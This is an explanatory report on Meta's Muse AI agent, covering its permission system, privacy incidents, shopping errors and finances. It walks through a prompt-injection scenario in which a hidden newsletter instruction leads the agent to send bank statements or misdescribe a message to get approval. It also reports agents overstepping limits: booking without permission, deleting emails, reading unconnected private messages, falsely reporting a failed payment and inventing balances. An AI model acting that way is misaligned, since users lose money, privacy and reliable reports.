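| Muse may send email, with approval each time | Ask the user |
| An earlier permission already covers this message | Let it through |

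In the second case, Sentinel asks the user itself, because a hijacked Muse could misdescribe the message, for example as a birthday greeting. Muse also cannot overrule the user's answer.

Email has separate permissions for reading and sending, and users can set finer limits within a service. According to Axios, a permission can apply to a single task, service or transaction, or last for a limited time. For example, someone planning a party could let Muse send invitations for one afternoon. If the newsletter arrived that night, the permission would have expired and Sentinel would have to ask the user. Users can change these permissions or disconnect a service at any time.

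A user who only wants summaries is therefore safer giving Muse read-only access to email. That would block the most direct form of the attack, but Muse could still read the mailbox and use a browser, so the attacker might try to get the bank statements out through a website. Sentinel also has to check that route, and a visit to a web page looks more ordinary than an email full of bank statements.

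Permissions also cannot ensure that an agent's messages are wise. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes a user who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the user's home address, but didn't tell the user that anyone was coming. The buyer drove for half an hour and left angry, without the keyboard. No attacker was involved. An agent has to write to buyers to sell a keyboard, and permission to do so covers messages containing a home address as well as those containing a price.

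Meta has used more than fixed rules for such judgements. In its 2025 guide, it said it would study whether "oversight agents" could give some of the approvals that people normally give, and it now describes Sentinel as an agent. A language model may therefore make some of Sentinel's decisions. It could detect that a home address does not belong in a first message to a buyer, which a simple rule would miss. But instructions hidden in the newsletter might also influence the model, whereas they could not change a fixed rule against sending email.

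### Approving without reading

Sentinel's questions help only if the user reads them, and Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and continues with less risky ones that the user has already authorised.

Suppose the user has approved nine harmless emails since breakfast. The tenth request, to send the bank statements, appears while they are getting off a train. They may well tap "approve" before noticing the address. The attacker would then get the statements even if every other part of the design had worked perfectly.

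Users would be more likely to notice each request if there were fewer of them, but Meta can only reduce the number by letting Muse do more without asking. Users are also much less likely to approve a Sentinel request by accident if it names the recipient and lists twelve bank statements than if it just says that Muse wants to send an email. Even a clear request may fail if the attacker's address resembles the bank's.

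Meta knew about this weakness before it released Muse. The 2025 guide says a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user is "blindly confirming" a warning. It also acknowledges that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for an agent that works in the background. Muse works in the background a lot, so its users will often get questions about jobs they are no longer thinking about.

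If the user approves the message, they may still notice it in the audit trail, a complete list of what Muse has done and plans to do. Someone who checks the list might cancel a planned message or discover one that has already been sent. They could then disconnect the email account and warn the bank, but they could not get the statements back. Few people will check a list like this every day, so it is probably most useful for working out what went wrong.

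### What the bug bounty has found

The largest reward in Meta's bug bounty for Muse is $300,000, for escaping the virtual machine into Meta's production services or internal networks. A prompt injection that affects one user, as in the newsletter example, can earn up to $130,000.

These are high rewards by Meta's standards. In May, Meta's bounty page listed top rewards of $130,000 for taking over someone's account and $20,000 for getting past two-factor authentication, the second check many services require after a password. Meta will therefore pay as much for a hijacked agent as for a hijacked account, which makes sense because the agent may have access to a dozen accounts.

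The first serious security flaw became public within three weeks of the release. An outside researcher had reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta initially rated it at the third-highest of five severity levels, which the company typically uses for incidents with significant impact. The account is based on an internal Meta report that The Information reviewed, and includes no evidence that an attacker used the flaw.

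Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning helps only if users can avoid the danger, so the attack may have depended partly on what a user clicked or approved. If so, Meta was again relying on users to read a message before dismissing it.

James also sent the findings about the exported files to the bounty programme and contacted several Meta employees. Both cases became public in September, less than a month after the release.

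## Can users trust it with private data?

People have good reason to be careful with Muse. In its first three months, it read private messages from apps that users had never connected, and a flaw in its sharing feature left thousands of chats open to strangers. There is no public evidence that Meta has used data from Muse for advertising. But Meta can technically look inside a user's virtual machine, and by early December it had not released the version designed to prevent this.

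Meta had some warning that trust would be a problem. In May, the Financial Times' source on the project described a "trust deficit" over health and financial details. People might worry that the agent will make a harmful mistake with their data, or that Meta will misuse or expose it. Better models and stricter checks can reduce mistakes, but they do not stop a company from misusing data.

### The agent that deleted its owner's email

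In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Yue wrote on X that she had told the agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, which had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so much larger that the agent had to condense the earlier conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Axios reported that the agent deleted files from her Mac, but Yue's posts were about her inbox.

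Nobody had attacked the agent, and its owner was an expert. The rule failed because it existed only as text in the conversation. In Muse, Sentinel enforces permissions, so a limit still applies even if the model's context no longer includes it. This enforcement doesn't help much if the user has already given Muse broad permission to manage a mailbox.

### Messages about other people's bank balances

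Meta's employees report Muse's faults in an internal feedback group and elsewhere. Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen of their posts for the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*.

One employee used Muse to check the weather and tides when fishing. In November it added, without being asked, that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's details. Other employees heard about childcare requests they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. A conversation about picking up a coffee table led to concern about a "possible cross-account context leak", in which text from one person's agent reaches another person.

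A leak like that would be very serious, because Meta gives each user a separate virtual machine to prevent it. But *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse instead appeared to be hallucinating, or making things up, because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. It tended to invent things about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Some people had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

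Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the cases "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations that Meta had already addressed. Ma reports that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", while Paul writes that Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Paul's account is better supported, because the explanation comes from Meta and Roberts said "many", not all. The exact amounts are weak evidence that the balances were real, since a language model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as $3,000. With the employee's consent, Meta could check what text his agent had received before it wrote the message.

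Hallucination would be the less alarming explanation, but still a problem. It would mean that prompts designed to bring people back to the app led the assistant to invent bank balances. Someone who believed a false balance might miss a payment or move money they needed. Meta also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, including some functions that are not available elsewhere, so the posts are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see these faults.

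### How Muse read Signal and Apple messages

Another employee, who was using Muse on her personal phone, received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them. She had not knowingly given Muse access to the app. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

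Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to find out how this could happen. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device:

- On an Android phone, Muse read the text from notifications.
- On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities use a computer.
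- On an iPhone, the requests failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

Muse could read Signal messages without breaking their encryption. A phone decrypts messages for its owner, and a program with access to notifications or the screen can read the decrypted text too.

Unlike the employee, the testers had asked Muse for the messages. Their results show that Muse can get into Signal this way, but the evidence that it does so unprompted comes from the employees' posts.

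Meta replied that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, which seems to contradict the colleague's post. Both may be partly right, since Reuters found that Muse was using permissions granted during setup, and people often agree to several requests in a row when they install an app. The employees may also have had a different version.

Either way, the result does not fit well with Meta's announcement, which said that people choose which apps Muse connects to "and exactly how much access it gets". Muse got around Meta's tool for connecting apps, so someone who had never connected Signal could reasonably think that Muse had no access to it.

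The Mac problem had been public since September, when the Inc. columnist Jason Aten accused Muse of reading his private messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that Muse did this without explicit permission. According to AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), Muse uploaded old and new messages to Meta's cloud even when the user had told it not to. Meta says Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. These steps guard against installing Muse by accident, but a person might agree to screen recording so that Muse can fill in a form, without expecting it to read years of conversations.

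Apple and Signal responded in November. Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. Signal updated its iPhone and Android apps to make it harder for agents to get into private chats, and turned the protection on by default. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) calls the update a useful new barrier.

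### Shared chats that strangers could open

In October, researchers at the security firm Claroc found private data from Muse on the open web. They could open pages from more than 6,800 links that users had created with Muse's "share" feature, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*.

When someone shared a chat, Muse created a web address containing the chat's title and a random string of characters meant to make the address impossible to guess. But when anyone opened the link, the full address could end up in a database of web addresses that people had looked up. The researchers searched one of these databases for other Muse links and wrote that "it took one query" to collect them.

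The pages included loan applications, bank transactions, income details, company revenue documents and a workplace's vacation calendar. The users had chosen to share these chats, but presumably only with the people they sent the links to. Meta told Ars Technica that it had turned the feature off.

The shared chat pages are stronger evidence of exposure than the bank messages, because outsiders found them and hallucination cannot explain them. There were few links for an agent with more than ten million accounts, and Wilkins does not report that criminals used them. But the separate virtual machines could not protect these users, because the sharing feature had put copies of their chats on public pages.

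### Notes on people who never signed up

Muse also keeps information about people who do not use it, such as the dietary needs of a user's dinner guests. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes the worry that Muse's memory will contain details about users' friends, relatives and contacts.

An agent can keep notes about people, as a human assistant would, but on a much larger scale because it can draw on years of email and messages. Muse stores these notes in Meta's cloud. Users can tell it to forget something, but in its announcement Meta described no such control for the people in the notes. Someone who writes to a Muse user may not know that an agent will read the message.

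### What Meta promises about ads and training

Meta promises that Muse does not share users' conversations or the data in their virtual machines with Meta's advertising systems. Muse also has no ads. This is a significant commitment because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

But the policy does not cover everything Muse does. If a user asks it to look for a pram on Facebook Marketplace, Facebook might record the search and use it to choose ads, just as it might if the user had searched directly. Meta did not address this in its announcement. Meta could also change the policy, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company was following it.

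The rules on model training are less protective. Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they turn this off. Many users will never change the setting, and some will not know it exists. If Muse summarises an email from a friend, the friend's words may become part of the interaction, but only the user can opt out.

Meta warns new users that the agent can get things wrong, and the terms they accept make them answerable for whatever it does. Under those terms, the user whose home address Muse sent to a buyer on Marketplace would be responsible for that message.

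### Can Meta look inside a user's machine?

David Singleton, vice-president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired that Meta could technically look inside a user's virtual machine, although its policies forbid it. SiliconANGLE concluded that users would still have to trust Meta to act appropriately.

Singleton's answer follows from how virtual machines work. Hatch's run on Meta's servers, and whoever controls a server can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on it. Isolating users' agents from each other does not prevent this. A dishonest employee or an attacker who took over the server might also be able to read the data, and a court could order Meta to hand over data it can read.

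Meta's planned solution is Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. It would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the server's owner cannot read. A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so that other software on the server sees only scrambled data.
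2. The processor produces a signed statement of which software is running in the protected area.
3. The user's phone checks the statement. If the software is what the user expects, the phone sends the key over an encrypted connection.
4. The virtual machine unlocks the user's files and works on them inside the protected area. It can keep working while the phone is off, because it holds the key in protected memory.

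If Meta builds it well, users would no longer have to rely on Meta's policy against looking at their data. Meta would have much less to give to a court, and an attacker who broke into the server would find mostly encrypted data.

The hardest part may be the language model, which currently runs outside the virtual machine. If Meta encrypted only the virtual machine, it could still see any text that Muse sent to the model. Meta says the new version will also protect conversations with Muse, so Meta will have to run the model in a protected environment too, or find another way to hide the text.

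Muse Confidential VM would not stop the agent's mistakes. A hijacked agent could still send bank statements to an attacker, and Muse could still invent a balance or read a Signal notification. Encryption might make faults harder to investigate, since Meta could not examine what happened without the user's help.

On 8 September, Meta promised the new version for "later this year". It had not announced a release by early December, so everyone using Muse then had the version that Meta could technically open.

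### Meta's privacy record

Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, would not trust Meta with this much access and control because of its record on user data, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

The best-known part of that record is from 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, that it had deceived users about their control over personal information. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the settlement. His dissent, quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Social Media Privacy*, argued that behavioural advertising makes money "by turning users into products".

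More recently, the Meta AI app launched in 2025 with a public feed of prompts that users had shared. The app could also draw on users' Facebook and Instagram profiles. An article reposted by EPIC (2025) called it "a privacy minefield".

In July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let people use someone else's likeness. The feature was on by default for public accounts, and Meta removed it from Instagram three days later, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

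In October, two Democratic senators began an inquiry into allegations that Meta's glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without their consent, and that Meta trains its AI models on those images (Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). Meta plans to bring Muse to those glasses, though the inquiry is not about Muse.

Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, argues in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can mislead people. A human agent, such as a lawyer, often has a duty to act in the client's interest, while an AI agent has no such duty. Schroeder also writes that many people have questioned whether Muse is just another way for Meta to collect personal data.

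That suspicion is hard to prove. Any assistant needs a lot of data to be useful, and Meta has promised to keep Muse's data out of its advertising systems. But Meta trains on users' interactions by default, which gives the suspicion some support.

Patrick Wardle, co-founder of the Apple security group Objective-See, has a different reason for advising people not to install Muse. Malware or an attacker already on someone's computer could use Muse's access to take over the person's "digital life" undetected. The danger would remain even if Meta kept every promise, and it also applies to other agents with similar access, including OpenClaw.

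Mark Zuckerberg replies that Meta designed Muse for privacy and security "from the ground up", and points to the secure password store and Muse Confidential VM. He has also used these protections to argue against industry-wide AI safety standards. He thinks companies already have reason to make safe products because they want to earn customers' trust and avoid legal trouble.

Meta's behaviour supports part of that argument. It withdrew the likeness feature within days and turned off Muse's sharing feature after researchers exposed the flaw. But in both cases it acted after release, when people's faces or documents were already at risk. Commercial pressure also works in the other direction, since it gives a company a reason to release early to get ahead of its rivals.

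### Have people been willing to use it?

Meta launched Muse amid internal concerns about how it handles sensitive data, but the app still reached the top of the App Store within days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). By late November it had an estimated 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. Meta says about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day.

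Meta's download and account figures do not measure how much people trust Muse. Meta promoted it heavily to users of its other apps, and someone can open an account to look up recipes without connecting a mailbox. The share of users who have connected a bank account or health app would be much better evidence of how willing people are to share the details the Financial Times' source had in mind, but Meta's figures do not include it.

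Some businesses won't let AI agents act for customers, even customers who trust them. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank will not let agents access customers' accounts and act for them, so its customers can't use Muse to move money there.

### Montana's investigation

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced an investigation of Muse by several American states. He is leading it and has not named the other states. The investigators want to know whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep Muse safe and secure, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

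Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that an attorney general can use before deciding whether to sue. It covers how Meta uses data from Muse, whether Muse creates a profile or page "for every person in the user's life", how minors use the agent, and how well Meta checks ages. The question about profiles could matter to people who never agreed to Meta's terms.

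Reuters' tests support the claim that Muse can read messages in apps the user did not connect, and Claroc found the shared chats. It is still unknown whether Muse revealed anyone's real bank balance in the messages to employees. 96.7 KISS FM conflates two of these problems when it reports that Muse may have exposed bank balances across accounts "through shared chat links". The employee's message about his balances arrived in an ordinary chat, not through a link.

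Knudsen called the allegations "troubling", but has not accused Meta of breaking the law. Montana settled with Meta earlier in the year over claims that the company designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to minors. Meta has 30 days to respond to the demand, so its answer is due in late December.

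## Can it shop for people, on Instagram and elsewhere?

Muse can buy things online, and shopping is its most common use. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that the average purchase was over $200, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. But some early users ran into costly errors, and Amazon and eBay have restricted the agent. The separate Instagram shopping tool that The Information reported in May does not appear to have come out.

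### The Instagram tool reported in May

Shopifreaks' *Meta builds AI agent called Hatch and a separate AI shopping tool* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the plan. A user would tap an item in the feed or in a Reel (a short Instagram video). They could then learn more about the item, go to an outside web page and complete the purchase without leaving Instagram.

Suppose a Reel shows someone making coffee with a blue kettle. A viewer who wants the kettle may now spend five minutes searching the comments for a link, a problem El Khyat (2026) describes in *Instagram is turning reels into shopping posts*. With the planned tool, the viewer would tap the kettle and pay for it a moment later.

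Meta wanted the tool to compete with TikTok Shop, which already lets people buy products inside TikTok. eMarketer's *Meta readies AI shopping agents for Instagram to rival TikTok Shop* forecast that 51% of Americans who shop through social networks would buy on TikTok in 2026 and 47.2% on Instagram. Many people use both, and the forecast counts buyers rather than money, so it is a poor guide to the gap in their sales. Meta had spent years trying to make Instagram a better place to shop, according to Android Authority. It had also recently let creators tag up to 30 products in a video, which Engadget thought might be groundwork for the new tool.

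Sellers have to sign up to TikTok Shop before people can buy from them there. Meta's tool would have gone to the seller's own website. That could have given Instagram a much wider range of goods, but only if AI agents were allowed to use those websites.

Android Central's *Meta's AI plans look agentic with a potential Instagram bot* reported that the bot could debut late in 2026, but the article confused the shopping tool with Hatch. There is no clear evidence that Meta also planned an agent to post on Instagram for users. The closest known case is Muse's attempt to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace.

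### What happened to the tool?

Meta aimed to launch the tool by the end of September. By early December there was no public sign that Meta had launched, postponed or cancelled it.

Meta did release other shopping features. In June it gave businesses ways to sell products during live streams on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *מטא מציגה* (2026). On 16 November, Instagram announced a partnership with Amazon that lets some creators add affiliate links, which pay them a commission when someone buys the product. Bell (2026) reported in *Instagram will let creators add Amazon affiliate links directly to their posts* that the links would work in Reels too. The links save viewers from searching the comments, but viewers still have to buy the product themselves.

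On 24 November, Meta added Muse to Instagram's direct messages in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that users can forward a post about a product and have Muse compare prices and options. Instagram also prompts people to use Muse to sort through their saved posts, according to *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026).

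Muse can also pay, so someone who sees the blue kettle can now send the Reel to Muse and ask it to buy one. That is most of what the May tool was meant to do, though sending a post to a chat is slower than tapping a picture. Meta may have merged the tool into Muse, since running two shopping agents in one app would make little sense. Meta has not announced this, and the tool could still be in development.

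### How Muse buys a kettle

When Meta released Muse, it described the payment system and the protections that come with it. A purchase would typically go like this:

1. The user asks for a blue kettle like the one in the Reel, for no more than $80. Muse searches shops' websites with the browser on its virtual machine, which the user can watch.
2. Muse finds one for $72, puts it in the cart and fills in the delivery address.
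3. Muse asks the user to approve the purchase. This is the user's last chance to notice that the kettle is green or that the address is out of date.
4. Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe, creates a card number that works only once. The shop charges that number, and Link collects the money from the user's own card or account.
5. The shop sends the kettle, as it would for any other order. If Muse can read the user's email, it can watch for the delivery notice.
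6. If the kettle arrives broken or never arrives, the user can claim under Link's purchase protection. Meta lists free cover for damaged and lost items, price drops, returns without a fee and a "return guarantee", all for eligible purchases.

The single-use number is useless to criminals who later break into the shop's records, but it doesn't prevent Muse from ordering the wrong kettle.

Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people were spending more than either company had expected. Zuckerberg did not give the old or new limits. The average of over $200 is a poor guide to a typical order, because a few hotel bookings can raise it even if most purchases are small.

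### The hotel room that Muse booked twice

The best-known purchase error happened within days of the release. In The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, a journalist describes trying to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), from the French site Le Fil IA, summarises what went wrong.

The journalist supplied payment details through a process that involved Chase bank and Stripe. Muse then displayed an error message saying that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number from Marriott, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, so the journalist did not have to pay for a second room.

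Le Fil IA reports the extra charge as $408 plus taxes and fees, but The Information's headline gives $414. The French site publishes AI-written summaries that nobody has checked, so $414 is the safer figure.

The false error message was probably the most serious fault. A person who believes a payment has failed will usually try again, and so will an agent. Asking for approval might not have helped, because the journalist did want a room. Single-use cards don't prevent a duplicate payment either, since the second attempt can use a new card number. The agent needs to check with the hotel or the bank whether the first payment went through before it tries again.

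In another case, a Meta employee said Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to Paul's investigation for Reuters, which Waldvogel (2026) quotes in a Mastodon post. This is more worrying than the hotel booking because Meta says Muse asks before every purchase. Either the approval step failed or the employee had given broader permission than they realised. Meta's staff also use different versions of Muse from the public, so customers may not face the same fault.

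Other tests went better. Shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked in The Verge's review, according to the AI news site AInauten. A Verge reader used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay, with prices, shipping details and notes on condition.

TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* tested a claim by Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that Muse could save a person $1,000, but Muse saved only $35 in the test.

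These are individual cases, and people are more likely to write about a mistake than about a purchase that went well. Nobody has published the share of Muse's purchases that go wrong. With millions of users, even a low error rate would mean many unwanted orders.

### Who pays when Muse buys the wrong thing?

In most cases the user bears the loss first, because Meta's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does. Link's protection covers many problems that can occur with any online order. Meta's list doesn't include a refund for an agent's mistake, although the return guarantee may have the same effect if the product can be returned.

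| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The kettle arrives broken or gets lost | Link, if the purchase is eligible |
| Muse orders a green kettle and the user approves it | The user, unless the shop or Link accepts a return |
| Muse books the same hotel room twice | The user, unless the hotel cancels one booking |
| Muse books a non-refundable stay without permission | Unclear; the user may have to dispute the charge |

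The last case is the hardest because American law limits what people owe for unauthorised charges on a credit card, but a bank could argue that someone who gave an agent a way to pay had authorised what it bought. The customer would reply that they had authorised only purchases they approved, and Muse's audit trail might then be the main evidence for either side.

Meta investigated after Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that it remained unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on a permission the seller had already given.

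### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after the release. Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant entirely and that Meta had declined. When Muse tries to shop on Amazon, a pop-up window now appears with a notice that the agent is not authorised.

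Amazon says that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an AI agent or which company had made it. An Amazon spokesman argues in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

TechSpot notes that the complaint about logins seems to contradict Meta's assurance that Muse cannot see passwords. Both can be true, because Meta's cloud holds the password even though Muse cannot read it. From Amazon's point of view, another company now has the means to log in to its customer's account.

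Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, partly by charging sellers to appear near the top of its search results. An agent looking for the cheapest blue kettle may ignore those placements. Amazon had already threatened Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for people, and is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

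Eight weeks after blocking Muse, Amazon agreed to take customers from Instagram through affiliate links. People who follow a link visit Amazon themselves and see its advertisements, which suggests that advertising matters to Amazon. But they also log in without giving Meta a password, so the partnership is consistent with Amazon's security argument too.

### Other shops and restaurants

eBay's rules prohibit "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review. Muse asks for approval, so its purchases might comply, and for two months it could at least browse the site. In November, The Verge found that eBay had begun to block it, though not consistently. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* that Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings instead. That could be dangerous, because a copy of a listing is also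 a common way to defraud shoppers.

Resy goes further by threatening to delete the accounts of customers who use automated agents. Those customers could lose reservations they have already made, which is worse than the inconvenience of a block. *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that within a week of Muse's launch in Britain, restaurants there complained that AI agents were phoning in bookings.

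Other companies see agents as a source of customers. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). Walmart allows agents it has approved, within limits the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

Even a shop that wants the business has practical reasons for caution. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* that an agent could refresh a page 500 times a minute to be first in line for a new product. Thousands of agents doing this at once could crash the site. Website owners also worry that agents will look for security flaws or get around purchase limits.

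Meta is developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a set of rules for how a customer's agent deals with a business. Its partners include Shopify, Walmart and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. Under the protocol, an agent would prove whom it is acting for, and the business could see what it was doing. Muse could then deal with a shop's own agent instead of clicking through the website. Meta says anyone will be able to use the protocol.

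This could deal with Amazon's complaint that Muse hides its identity and the risk of crashed websites, but it would not remove the fear of losing direct contact with customers. If people ask Muse for a kettle and never visit a shop's website, Meta gains influence over which shops they buy from, and it plans to charge those shops a fee. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, acknowledged in October that adoption "will likely be uneven", but expects more businesses to join once agents have shown they can operate safely.

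## Can it repay Meta's spending on AI?

Muse is unlikely to repay Meta's spending on AI in the next few years, but Meta does not need it to cover that spending alone. The company expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting assets in 2026. By late October more than ten million people had set up Muse, and Meta expects most users to stay on the free version. Meta's advertising business, which also benefits from the new computers, brought in $13 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

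### How the forecast grew

In its first-quarter results on 29 April, Meta (2026) raised its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, mainly because it expected to pay more for components. A smaller part of the increase was for data centres that it would need in later years. Much of the extra money would therefore not buy more computing power.

Meta raised the bottom of the range in July and again in October, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Free cash flow, in the last column, is the cash left from a company's business after capital expenditure.

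| Date of forecast | Forecast for 2026 | Spent in the latest quarter | Free cash flow in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29 April | $115–135 billion | – | – |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |

Meta's spending will roughly double in 2026, from $72.2 billion in 2025. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months, far more than it spent in any of the first three quarters.

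Some headlines give only the top of Meta's spending forecast. Hong (2026), in *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year*, calculates an increase of 101% over 2025. The forecast at the time was $130 billion to $145 billion, and the lower figure would be an increase of 80%. Analysts expected about $140 billion, according to a research note by Melissa Otto of S&P Global, cited by Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

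The forecast probably understates the cost of Meta's computing. CFi.CN's *Meta收窄2026资本支出预测 AI数据中心投资持续加码* (2026) reports that Meta is developing some data centres with partners such as the investment company BlackRock, to avoid taking on more debt. Meta also rents computing power from other companies, which counts as a running cost.

### What investors objected to

Investors "flinched" at the April increase in Meta's spending forecast, according to *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026). The rest of the results gave them little to complain about, since revenue had risen 33% and operating profit 30%.

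By July, the spending was visible in Meta's accounts. Free cash flow had fallen to $784 million from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and the company had borrowed almost $25 billion during the quarter. *Meta earnings series 2/2* (Levi Li, 2026) describes a widening gap between the fast-growing advertising business and the cost of building AI infrastructure. Meta's shares fell about 5% after the stock market closed on the day it reported these results.

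Meta's business generated roughly $32 billion in cash in each of the first three quarters. Quarterly capital expenditure rose from about $20 billion to $35 billion over the same period, and by the third quarter it exceeded the cash the business generated. Meta had $82.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money. But it also had $83.7 billion of debt, and it cannot keep increasing its spending at this rate without more income or more borrowing.

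Legal costs come out of the same money. Meta's third-quarter expenses included $9.9 billion for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health. Hours before the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal the penalty, which is more than twice its free cash flow for the first nine months of the year.

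Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May to reduce costs, and it is moving money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality and glasses division, to AI. In January 2027 it will create a class of non-voting shares, which it could sell to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

In October, by contrast, the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, even though Meta had again raised the bottom of its forecast and free cash flow was negative. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) linked the rise to AI's effect on revenue, and Gerut reported that investors were looking at sales growth and the early popularity of Meta's new AI tools. In September, soon after the release of Muse, the shares had risen more than 11% in a single session, according to PYMNTS.

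Investors seem more willing to accept the spending when they can see a product that people use. But a rising share price reflects what they expect Meta to earn, and Otto wrote just before the October results that investors still wanted a clearer explanation of how the spending would produce returns.

### How Meta plans to make money from Muse

Most people use Muse for free, within a weekly allowance. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month, and Meta reportedly considered a higher price too. Muse has no advertising.

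On 21 October Zuckerberg announced that Meta will also earn money by charging businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. He did not give a rate or a starting date. Customers will not see the fee, but businesses could raise their prices to cover it.

Zuckerberg expects companies to buy subscriptions too, either for their staff or to win customers through Muse. This comes from *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's abridged, AI-assisted translation of the results call. In the same translation, he tells investors that users will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to improve the content and advertisements they see there. Connecting the apps would presumably need the user's consent, because Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations out of its advertising systems. It would also let Meta earn advertising money from an agent that shows no ads.

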